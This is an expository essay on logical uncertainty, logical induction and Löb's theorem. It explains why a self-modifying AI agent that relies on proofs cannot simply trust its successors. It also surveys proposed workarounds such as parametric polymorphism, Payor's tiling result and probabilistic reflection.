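# Logical induction and probabilistic reasoning about an AI's own software

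## The question, and what a proof about a program is

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These statements can be famous conjectures or claims about computer programs, such as "this program never returns a negative number". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the method in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. They describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", so the work is of interest for what it shows to be possible in principle.

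One reason to care about such probabilities is that some AI systems can rewrite their own software. Before such a system switches to new code, it should have good grounds for thinking that the code will behave correctly. The best grounds would be a mathematical proof. But proofs about programs can be very hard to find, and Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic, implies that a consistent reasoner cannot prove in general that its own proofs can be trusted. Could a probability based on good enough reasoning replace the proof?

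Suppose, for example, that an agent runs a machine through a controller, a program that takes a sensor reading and returns a power setting. The controller is slow, and the agent may replace it with a faster program, module B. Readings and settings are whole numbers, and B returns a setting for every reading. A setting above 100 would wreck the machine, so before switching, the agent needs to know that B never returns one. The agent has B's complete source code, but it cannot test every reading because B accepts numbers of any size.

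### Programs as sentences of arithmetic

An exact proof that B meets the requirement would be a derivation in a formal theory. A formal theory has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A derivation is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine can check whether a given sequence is a derivation. Finding a derivation may still take ingenuity or luck.

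The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe the natural numbers, starting with zero and the step from each number to the next, and they cover addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. By induction, if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In an inconsistent theory every sentence has a derivation, so the theory would prove both that B is safe and that B is unsafe, and the agent could learn nothing from either derivation.

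Statements in the language of PA are about numbers, so a claim about B has to be translated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes Gödel numbering as a purely mechanical way of assigning numbers to the terms, formulas and proofs of a theory. The source code of B is also a string of symbols, so one can encode it as a number in the same way. One can also encode the full record of a run, the list of states that the computer passes through from input to output, as a single (huge) number. The claim that a given number encodes a correct run of B on input 7, ending in output 40, then becomes a statement about divisibility, remainders and the like, which the language of PA can express.

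In general, for any computable function f that returns a value for every input, there is a formula γ(n, v) of PA such that f(n) = y exactly when PA proves that y is the only v for which γ(n, v) holds. The sentence "B(7) ≤ 100" is then shorthand for "for every v, if γ(7, v), then v ≤ 100", where γ is the formula for B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that nobody has to compute f(3) to write down a sentence about it. The sentence contains the function's definition, so an agent can quickly write down a claim about a computation that would take a thousand years.

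The requirement on module B now gives rise to two kinds of sentence:

For one input n: B(n) ≤ 100.

For all inputs: for every x, B(x) ≤ 100.

Given enough time, the agent can always settle a claim about one input. It runs B on n and turns the record of the run into a proof of the claim or of its negation. A single bad output refutes a claim about all inputs, but no number of good outputs proves it, so a proof has to come from the structure of the program. Sometimes this is easy. For example, if the last line of B replaces any result above 100 with 100, a short proof shows that B's output never exceeds 100 on any input.

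Sometimes the proof is hard. Suppose B were a program that, on input x (starting from 1), checks whether the even number 2x + 2 is the sum of two primes, and returns 0 if it is and 101 if it is not. Then "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100" is exactly Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for centuries. Nobody would write a controller like this, but the example shows that a simple-looking bound on outputs can be arbitrarily hard to prove. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also implies that, if PA is consistent, there are programs for which the claim about all inputs is true but PA has no proof of it.

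When a derivation exists, the agent can rely on it as long as PA is consistent. Suppose PA proves "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100" but B(7) is 140. The run of B on 7 would then supply a derivation of "B(7) = 140", and PA would prove both that B(7) is at most 100 and that it is not. So if PA is consistent, the proved bound holds. The difficulty lies in the assumption that PA is consistent, which is where Löb's theorem comes in.

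The same translation works when B is the agent's own program. The agent's source code is also a string of symbols, so claims about what the agent will output are also sentences of arithmetic. The recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, shows how to write a program that has access to its own code, which avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) relies on this theorem for statements that a reasoner makes about itself, where other logicians have added special symbols for knowledge and belief.

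An exact proof is only about the text of B, run on an ideal computer. It does not protect against a mistake in the translation, the wrong choice of 100 as the bound, or a faulty processor. The philosopher Fallis, who has written about how mathematicians treat evidence, observes that people sometimes prefer inductive evidence to deductive proof when they want to establish that a program does what it should. He cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

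### Being unsure about a program one already knows

Now suppose the agent has no proof about B and has not run B on the reading 7, so it is unsure whether B(7) exceeds 100. What kind of uncertainty is this?

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows which algorithm the computer runs may still be unsure about the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. Thinking will not remove this empirical uncertainty; they have to look at the coin. They may also be unsure because they have not worked out what the algorithm does, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. This is logical uncertainty. The answer follows from what they already know, so they could reach it by thinking for longer. For module B, uncertainty about what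 the sensor will read tomorrow is empirical, and uncertainty about what B returns for a reading of 7 is logical.

The topic is old, but for a long time it had no accepted theory. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, stated that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory account of it yet existed. Ordinary probability theory does not provide one, for a simple reason explained below.

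The mathematician Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the rules in a compact form. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent if a trivially true sentence gets probability 1, if equivalent sentences get the same probability, and if

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

for any sentences φ and ψ. Now let A be a premise and C one of its consequences. Since A implies C, the sentence "C and A" is equivalent to A. The third rule then gives P(C) = P(A) + P(C and not A), and this is at least P(A). A coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of every consequence as of its premise.

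Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi should give the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" a probability of about one in ten, but coherence forbids this. If the sentence is true, a long but routine calculation derives it from the axioms of arithmetic, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit. If it is false, the same calculation derives its negation, and the reasoner must give the sentence probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner whose degrees of belief obey the probability rules) must be at least as sure of this as that 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

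Coherence leaves room for doubt only about sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. This follows from a theorem that Yuan states and believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman. Under this theorem, the coherent assignments that give every theorem of PA probability 1 correspond exactly to probability distributions over the models of PA, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. A sentence that PA proves is true in every model, so it gets probability 1 however long its shortest proof is. Every claim about a single input to module B therefore gets 0 or 1, and the claim about all inputs can get an intermediate value only if PA cannot decide it. Coherent probabilities cannot express the uncertainty of an agent that merely has not had time to run the program.

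An agent also could not adopt the coherent ideal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable distribution assigns probabilities consistently with a sufficiently rich theory. An actual algorithm therefore cannot be fully consistent at any finite time, so its designer has to look for a weaker property that is still worth having.

*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) gives a good argument against treating uncertainty about a digit of pi as a failure of rationality. Mathematicians are unsure whether various large numbers are prime, although the answers follow from the axioms. If rationality ruled out this uncertainty, it would be of no interest for mathematics, because a rational agent would already know every theorem and could not do any mathematics.

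Easwaran also discusses two ways around the problem. The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed treating each statement of interest as an unanalysed unit, which hides the logical connections within and between statements. The reasoner can then be unsure about those connections, but it must still recognise every tautology built from the units, including those too long for anyone to check. Gaifman proposed assigning probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, such as those short enough to grasp, and requiring coherence only for inferences that stay inside the set. But an extremely long proof can consist entirely of short sentences, and it seems reasonable to be unsure of its conclusion too.

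Others have suggested applying the rule about consequences only once the reasoner has proved that C follows from A. This seems right but incomplete. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open the main question of what probability C should get when the reasoner suspects a connection but has not yet proved it. An agent with an untested module has to answer this question.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic proof"

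The phrase "probabilistic proof" invites confusion, because people use it for three different things.

Philosophers of mathematics mostly use "probabilistic proof" to mean a randomised check of a claim. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* defines it as a "yes" from an algorithm that makes random choices, can wrongly answer "yes", and has a known bound on the chance of that error. The usual example is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. The randomness is in the checking procedure, and the bound on the error comes from a theorem about that procedure.

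Mathematicians also use the phrase for exact theorems whose proofs involve a random process. Hamami mentions the "probabilistic method", which proves that an object with some property exists by showing that a randomly chosen object has the property with probability greater than zero. The conclusion is as certain as any other theorem. Exact theorems about random programs are similar. If module B made random choices as it ran, one might derive from the axioms that, on any given input, its output exceeds 100 with probability at most one in a million. The probability would be part of the sentence being proved, and the proof would be an ordinary derivation.

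The remaining meaning is a probability for a sentence that nobody has proved. The sentence "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100" does not involve chance, and B may be deterministic. A probability of 99% for it describes how confident a reasoner is, given the reasoning it has done so far. Logical induction assigns probabilities of this kind. In the sense that matters for the agent's decision, a "probabilistic proof" is reasoning that justifies a high probability for a sentence without deriving it.

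Such a probability is harder to justify than the result of a randomised check. Easwaran illustrates the difference with Goldbach's conjecture. Most mathematicians are convinced of it, partly because the first several million integers contain no counterexample. But he does not count this evidence as a probabilistic proof in his sense, because there is no agreement on how likely a counterexample would have been to turn up by now if the conjecture were false. An agent that has run B on a million readings and seen no output above 100 has the same problem. Unless it knows something about how a faulty module's bad inputs would be distributed, it cannot turn the million successes into a probability.

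To judge whether the figure is well-founded, we can use the seventeen conditions for good reasoning under logical uncertainty that Garrabrant and colleagues collect, many of them from earlier literature. For example, the sentences "B(7) = 40" and "B(7) = 140" about module B exclude each other, so once a reasoner has noticed this, the probabilities it gives them should add up to no more than 1, even if it has never run B on 7. If it knows nothing specific about a claim, its probability should match the rate at which similar claims turn out true, which is why one in ten is right for a far digit of pi. About 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% should be true.

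Their algorithm meets twelve of the seventeen requirements, some only in the long run. One of those it misses, proposed by Gaifman, bears directly on the agent's problem. It requires a reasoner's belief in a true claim of the form "for every x" to approach certainty as the examples it has checked approach all the examples. No computable method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit can do this for every such claim. So for some modules that never exceed 100, such a reasoner could check inputs forever without its probability for the claim about all inputs approaching 1.

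## Why a reasoner cannot prove that its own proofs are sound

If the agent finds a derivation in PA showing that module B never returns a setting above 100, it can rely on the result as long as PA is consistent. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that PA cannot prove its own soundness, or even its own consistency, unless it is inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot use PA to justify trusting everything PA proves.

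### Löb's theorem

Derivations are strings of symbols, so the claim "PA proves P" translates into a sentence of arithmetic, just as claims about programs do. Logicians write □P for this sentence. If P is "B(7) ≤ 100", then □P is the claim that some number encodes a derivation of "B(7) ≤ 100". P → Q means "if P, then Q".

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □, known as the provability conditions:

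- Necessitation: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- Distribution: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- Inner necessitation: PA proves □P → □□P.

Necessitation holds because checking a derivation is a finite computation, and PA can reproduce any finite computation. Distribution holds because joining a derivation of P → Q to a derivation of P and adding one line gives a derivation of Q. Inner necessitation holds because the argument for necessitation is elementary enough to carry out inside PA.

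None of these conditions allows the step from □P to P, which an agent needs in order to act on P knowing only that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. PA can therefore prove "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" only for sentences P that it proves anyway.

The proof needs one more ingredient, the diagonal lemma, which supplies sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, the lemma gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P, so L amounts to "if PA proves L, then P". Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following lines:

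1. L → (□L → P), from the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P), by distribution.
5. □L → (□□L → □P), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → □□L, by inner necessitation.
7. □L → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, by assumption.
9. □L → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, because line 9 is equivalent to L.
11. □L, from line 10 by necessitation.
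12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines hold for any P, including false ones. The proof does not use the assumption until line 8, and from there P follows in four steps.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the result with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA proved the harmless-looking claim that if PA can prove the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true, PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, and so would prove something false.

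Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we take P to be "0 = 1". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so "PA is consistent" amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1". Suppose PA proved its own consistency in this form. An implication with a false premise is true, so PA would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

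Moving to stronger axioms does not help, because the same argument applies to any formal system that includes PA.

### A machine that rewrites itself only on proof

The best-known design for an agent that relies on exact proofs about its own code is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that starts with two programs, an ordinary one that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, and for a proof that running this program now has higher utility than continuing to search. Once it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may overwrite any of the software, including the searcher.

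Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, whenever the machine rewrites itself in this way, doing so is better than waiting for a later rewrite. This holds because the machine compares the rewrite with continuing to search, and the value of searching takes into account every rewrite it might find later.

The search is efficient only in a weak sense. The machine tries all proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the time in proportion to its prior probability. If some program would find the proof in a given number of steps, the machine needs at most a constant multiple of that number. But the constant is one divided by the program's probability. For a program of 50 instructions, each drawn from ten possibilities, the constant would be 10 to the power of 50.

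The machine also has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it can never prove that any change is an improvement. He does not think this should worry us, since humans could not do much without a proof either.

I think a more serious gap lies in what the optimality theorem assumes.

The theorem describes what follows once the machine has found a proof. The human reader assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine cannot prove this. Yet the value of a rewrite that leaves a proof searcher in place depends on the later rewrites that searcher will approve. Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later ones it leads to. The proof therefore has to cover those later rewrites, even though the only information the machine has about them is that each will come with its own proof.

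### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem with a much simpler agent. It takes an action b only after proving Safe(b) in PA, where Safe(b) means that b either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent should be able to approve a successor much like itself, which can approve another, and so on, a pattern they call tiling.

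The successor has the same axioms as its parent but may be faster or better informed, so the parent should be able to trust it without predicting its particular actions. This is the Vingean principle, and it makes sense because a parent that could predict every action would have little use for the successor. Fallenstein and Soares wrote about this kind of reasoning in a report MIRI released in 2015.

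Before switching the successor on, the parent has to prove that doing so is safe. The obvious argument runs as follows:

1. For every action b, if the successor does b, then □Safe(b). The parent can prove this by reading the successor's code, which lets it act only on a valid proof.
2. For every action b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. For every action b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
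4. If the successor does nothing, nothing that matters changes.
5. Switching on the successor is safe. This follows from lines 3 and 4.

The argument fails at line 2. If PA proved that line, it would prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for each action b, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. So a parent with sound axioms cannot prove line 2, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle. Without that line, the parent knows that its successor will have proofs of safety but cannot conclude that the successor's actions will be safe.

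The obstacle does not arise if module B is only a controller that caps its own output at 100. The difficulty begins when B also has an update routine, which can replace B with any controller D once it finds a proof in PA of Bound(D), the claim that D never returns more than 100. The agent can prove that □Bound(D) holds for any D that B installs. To conclude that the machine will be safe after an update, the agent also needs □Bound(D) → Bound(D) for every D that B might consider.

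PA easily proves that the controller that returns 140 for every reading breaks the bound. So the agent would have to show that PA does not also prove that this controller keeps the bound, which would amount to proving PA consistent. The agent cannot prove that B's update routine will never find a valid derivation of a falsehood and install a controller that wrecks the machine.

### Limiting the length of proofs

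No real module would search through proofs of every length, so suppose that B's update routine considers only derivations of at most k characters. Let □ₖP mean that P has such a derivation. Could the agent trust proofs within this limit?

For a single fixed limit k, PA can in principle prove □ₖBound(D) → Bound(D). If Bound(D) has a derivation of at most k characters, PA proves Bound(D), and the implication follows. If it has none, PA can prove that by checking every string of at most k characters, and the implication follows again. But even a two-symbol alphabet gives 2 to the power of a million strings of a million characters, and an agent that could check them all would already have done the work it meant to leave to B.

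What the agent needs is a general argument that works for every limit without going through the strings. Critch shows that Löb's theorem returns for arguments of this kind. Let p(k) be a claim about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves, for all k at once, that a derivation of p(k) with at most f(k) characters would make p(k) true, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. (Critch uses a version of PA that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations.)

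Critch's proof follows the same steps as the twelve lines above but also counts characters. Combining a derivation of a characters with one of b characters takes a + b characters plus a constant. Applying a general theorem to a particular k adds roughly as many characters as k has binary digits. Proving inside the system that a given derivation exists also takes characters, and Critch expects their number to grow only in proportion to the derivation's length in real theorem provers. If so, f only needs to grow faster than every constant multiple of the number of binary digits in k. The square of that number grows fast enough, and for k = 10 to the power of 100 it is only about 110,000 characters.

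For an example that matters to the agent, let Dₖ be the controller that always returns 100 + k. If PA could prove □ₖBound(Dₖ) → Bound(Dₖ) for all k at once, then by Critch's theorem it would also prove that Dₖ keeps the bound for every large k, which is false. So with a limit on proof length, the agent can justify trusting its proofs for each limit separately, using an enormous amount of computation, but it has no general argument that covers every limit.

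Critch's main application of the same theorem is to show how programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs find such a proof and cooperate if k is large enough. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either got this wrong or gave an invalid argument. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program seems to be waiting for the other. But the theorem's premise holds by construction, since a short proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy makes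 it cooperate, whereas a proof that a controller keeps its bound does not make the controller keep it.

### Exact ways around the obstacle

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms than its parent. Let PA+1 be PA with extra axioms stating that whatever PA proves about any number is true, let PA+2 add the same kind of axioms about PA+1, and so on. An agent that uses PA+10 can prove line 2 of the argument above for a successor that uses PA+9. But after ten rewrites the agent is down to PA and cannot approve another successor of this kind. Starting from an infinite level does not help, because each successor must be at a lower level than its parent and every descending sequence of these levels is finite.

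The successors also lose real mathematical ability. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule. For each starting height of the monster, PA proves that the player always eventually wins. PA cannot prove this for all heights at once, but PA+1 can.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite chain of theories that never gets weaker. Each theory has axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. The plain version of this chain fails because raising all the index numbers by one turns any derivation in the first theory into a derivation in the second. The first theory would then prove its own soundness and so be inconsistent. To block this step, they make the nth theory's axioms apply only if n does not encode a derivation of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. PA can check this condition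 for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n. The resulting theories are consistent, and an agent with these axioms could approve its successors. However, the first theory proves that ZF is inconsistent, so the agent would believe this too, although mathematicians generally believe it is false.

Parametric polymorphism lets the parent and successor share the same axioms. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the extended theory proves a sentence, then that sentence is true when we replace κ with κ − 1. The theory is consistent because its axioms hold when κ is 0, and if they hold when κ is n, they also hold when κ is n + 1.

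An agent using this theory proves that an action is safe for the next κ steps, instead of trying to prove that it is safe forever. When the agent considers a successor that works in the same way, it can conclude that the successor's actions will be safe for κ − 1 steps, which is enough because one step passes before the successor acts. From outside the theory, we can see that κ could be any number, so the guarantee extends to any finite number of steps. But the agent never proves that its successors will be safe without limit, and it is not clear what κ should mean to the agent.

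In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea in working software. HOL is higher-order logic, a formal system for making general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in this logic, to describe a copy of HOL inside HOL. They wanted to show that if the inner copy proves a sentence, the sentence is true in the outer logic.

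They started from an earlier soundness theorem, which shows that anything the inner logic proves is true in every model of that logic. Their software then builds a particular model in which the inner version of a sentence means the same as the outer version, and proves this match for each sentence the user supplies. Together, these results show that if the inner logic proves the inner version of a supplied sentence, the outer version is true.

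The method requires an extra assumption, that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had already shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory, and the new work derives the existence of a model of set theory from a simpler axiom. The outer logic can use this axiom to justify the inner one, but the inner logic cannot use it again to justify a third. To allow repeated replacement, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and implement model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. The method works on a real theorem prover, but its users have to accept axioms that go well beyond HOL's.

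The most recent proposal changes what the agent has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) considers a program that is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. (Payor makes this precise using all finite chains.) A natural design is a program that accepts Y when it finds a proof that Y is good. But proving that this program is itself good requires showing that □Good(Y) → Good(Y) for every Y, which is the same obstacle as before.

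Payor replaces "good" with a slightly different property, written here as Good\*. A program has this property if it takes the chocolate and if PA proves Good\*(Y) for every successor Y that it accepts. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a claim about provability, so the diagonal lemma allows it. Suppose a program accepts Y exactly when it finds a proof of Good\*(Y). Showing that this program has the property requires showing that □Good\*(Y) → □Good\*(Y), which is trivial. The program can therefore accept a copy of itself, as well as the program of the original design.

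This result is elegant, but it does not remove the need for trust. If the agent applied it to module B, it would learn that every future controller will come with a proof of the new property. Concluding that those controllers will all keep the bound still requires assuming that the proofs are sound. We can make this assumption from outside, but the agent cannot prove it. Payor calls the fix "brittle" and notes that the idea goes back at least 13 years. The fix also fails for a slightly different successor, one that accepts Y on finding a proof that a proof of Good\*(Y) exists.

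### Is the obstacle real?

One might object that this seems to cause no problems in practice. Programmers prove programs correct without first proving that arithmetic is consistent, and people make plans that depend on their own future decisions without a theorem about their own soundness. One could also require a proof of safety for every change to a program.

Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from verifying most programs. For example, an agent can prove that a program's last line caps its output, because that proof is about the program's text. But a proof-based agent requires a proof for every change, and the obstacle appears when a change can affect the part of the system that checks the proofs. The agent can verify a single program by proving one sentence about it, but to trust a whole reasoning process, it needs to know that □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) for every sentence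 P that the process may ever act on, including sentences that nobody has written down yet.

Program verification does meet the obstacle when the program is itself a proof checker. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison used HOL Light, a relative of HOL4, to verify a detailed model of its own core, which is about 400 lines of code. He could not expect to prove in HOL that HOL is consistent. Instead, he proved that HOL is consistent using HOL plus an axiom about large sets, and he used ordinary HOL to prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

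These results are still useful. Harrison observes that almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives have involved renaming variables, and that such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. He thinks it unlikely that a bug in HOL Light produced the proof of HOL Light's correctness, partly because a different program, Isabelle/HOL, can check the proof. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, later extended the work to cover definitions and a verified implementation of the core. Engineers can therefore get strong reassurance about a proof checker from stronger axioms, weaker target systems and independent checks, but not from a system that proves its own soundness.

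Someone who leaves a decision until tomorrow expects to decide sensibly, but this expectation is not a proof, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. Whether this kind of confidence is good enough for an AI depends on how many changes it makes to its own code. If each change had a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals, an agent that made a billion changes should expect about a thousand corruptions. An agent relying on ordinary confidence would need to be far more careful with each change than people usually are, or make far fewer changes.

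Still, the human case suggests that an agent might not need to be certain about its own reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents would approve their successors.

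## What changes when certainty is replaced by high probability

Armstrong's observation rests on a small change to Löb's proof. Suppose the agent acts on a sentence once it is at least 99% confident of it, instead of waiting for a proof. Let Pr(P) be the probability the agent gives to the sentence P, and let Likely(P) be the claim that Pr(P) is at least 0.99. The agent's theory is now PA with an extra symbol for Pr, so the agent can reason about its own probabilities. If we replace □ with Likely in the twelve lines of Löb's proof, the argument fails.

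### Where Löb's proof fails

The first three lines still hold. The sentence L is now equivalent to Likely(L) → P. A coherent reasoner is at least as sure of a consequence as of its premise, so if L has a probability of at least 0.99, Likely(L) → P does too.

Line 4 fails because it combines two uncertain premises. It requires that if Likely(L) → P and Likely(L) each have a probability of at least 0.99, then P does too. But each premise may be false with probability 0.01, and P may be false in both cases, so the premises only guarantee that P has a probability of at least 0.98. For example, an agent that is 99% sure its sensor works, and 99% sure that if the sensor works, the machine is cool, may be only 98% sure that the machine is cool. The proof's assumption that P is true if its probability is at least 0.99 does not apply when that probability is 0.98.

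We could try to rescue the proof with a stronger assumption, that P is true if its probability is at least 0.98. The loss at line 4 then no longer matters, but the proof still depends on line 6, which now requires that whenever the agent gives L a probability of at least 0.99, it is at least 99% sure that it does so. An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly meets this requirement, but one that knows them only approximately may not. If L's probability is exactly 0.99, such an agent might know only that it is above 0.98999. The proof can't use that lower figure because L is about the threshold 0.99, so any error in the agent's self-knowledge, however small, blocks the proof.

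Löb's theorem is false for probabilities, and "0 = 1" is a counterexample. The agent can prove that 0 ≠ 1. Suppose it can also prove that it gives 0 ≠ 1 probability 1, and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Then it can prove that Pr(0 = 1) is 0, and therefore that Likely(0 = 1) is false. An implication with a false premise is true, so the agent can prove Likely(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem held for Likely, the agent could also prove 0 = 1, which a consistent agent cannot do.

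The same reasoning helps with the controller that returns 140 for every reading. An agent that relies on exact proofs cannot rule out that PA proves this controller keeps the bound. A probabilistic agent only has to show that it will never be 99% sure that the controller keeps the bound. It can show this using the rule about negations, because it can prove that the controller breaks the bound.

However, none of this gives the agent a reason to trust a successor. To trust every controller a successor might install, the agent would need Likely(Bound(D)) → Bound(D) for every D. We should not want it to prove that, because if its probabilities are accurate, about one in a hundred of the claims to which it assigns 99% probability will be false. It needs a looser principle that connects what a reasoner believes about its probabilities with what those probabilities are. It is also not yet clear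 whether any reasoner can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities without contradicting itself.

### Self-knowledge with a tiny error

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced an answer to this by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They started from a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which implies that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate that picks out its own true sentences, because one could use it to write a sentence equivalent to its own untruth. They asked whether a language could instead contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences.

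They take a theory T, such as the standard theory of sets, and add the symbol Pr to its language. They then look for a coherent function Pr that gives every theorem of T probability 1 and is also right about itself. The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* begins with the most natural way to say "right about itself". For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

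a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

No function satisfies this principle. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If Pr(G) is below 1, then by the principle the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is below 1. That claim is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) is 1, a contradiction. So Pr(G) must be 1. The reasoner is then certain of G, and therefore certain that Pr(G) is below 1. By the right-to-left direction of the principle, Pr(G) is below 1, which is another contradiction.

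Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction:

If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

This is the reflection principle. The argument about G still shows that Pr(G) is 1, but it stops there because the step from right to left is no longer available. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is below 1, which is false. But for each rational number below 1, such as 0.999999, it is also certain that Pr(G) is above that number. Its error about its own probability for G is therefore smaller than any positive rational number.

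A weaker form of the converse still holds. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then Pr(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. If Pr(φ) were below a or above b, the reasoner would be certain of that and would give the claim probability 0.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives a more everyday example, a sentence H equivalent to "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If Pr(H) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, so it would assign H probability 1. If Pr(H) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that too, so it would assign H probability 0. Pr(H) must therefore be exactly 0.3. The reasoner then thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability for H is very slightly below 0.3, but it is certain that the probability is above 0.2999.

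### Why such a function exists

Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem to show that some function satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence at once. Let A be the set of all coherent functions that give T's theorems probability 1. For any function Pr in A, we can list every true statement that places one of its values strictly between two rational numbers, such as "0.2 < Pr(φ) < 0.4". A function Q in A *describes* Pr if Q gives every statement on this list probability 1. The reflection principle requires a function to describe itself.

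The sentence H, which states that Pr(H) is below 0.3, shows why one might expect to find a function that describes itself. If Pr(H) is below 0.3, every function that describes Pr gives H probability 1. If Pr(H) is above 0.3, every such function gives H probability 0. If Pr(H) is exactly 0.3, the list only contains statements such as "0.29 < Pr(H) < 0.31", which leave open whether Pr(H) is slightly below 0.3, so a function that describes Pr can give H any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of the describing function's probability for H against Pr(H) therefore stays at 1 up to 0.3, drops straight down, and continues at 0. The two probabilities are equal on the diagonal, which crosses the vertical part of the graph at 0.3. Without the vertical part, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

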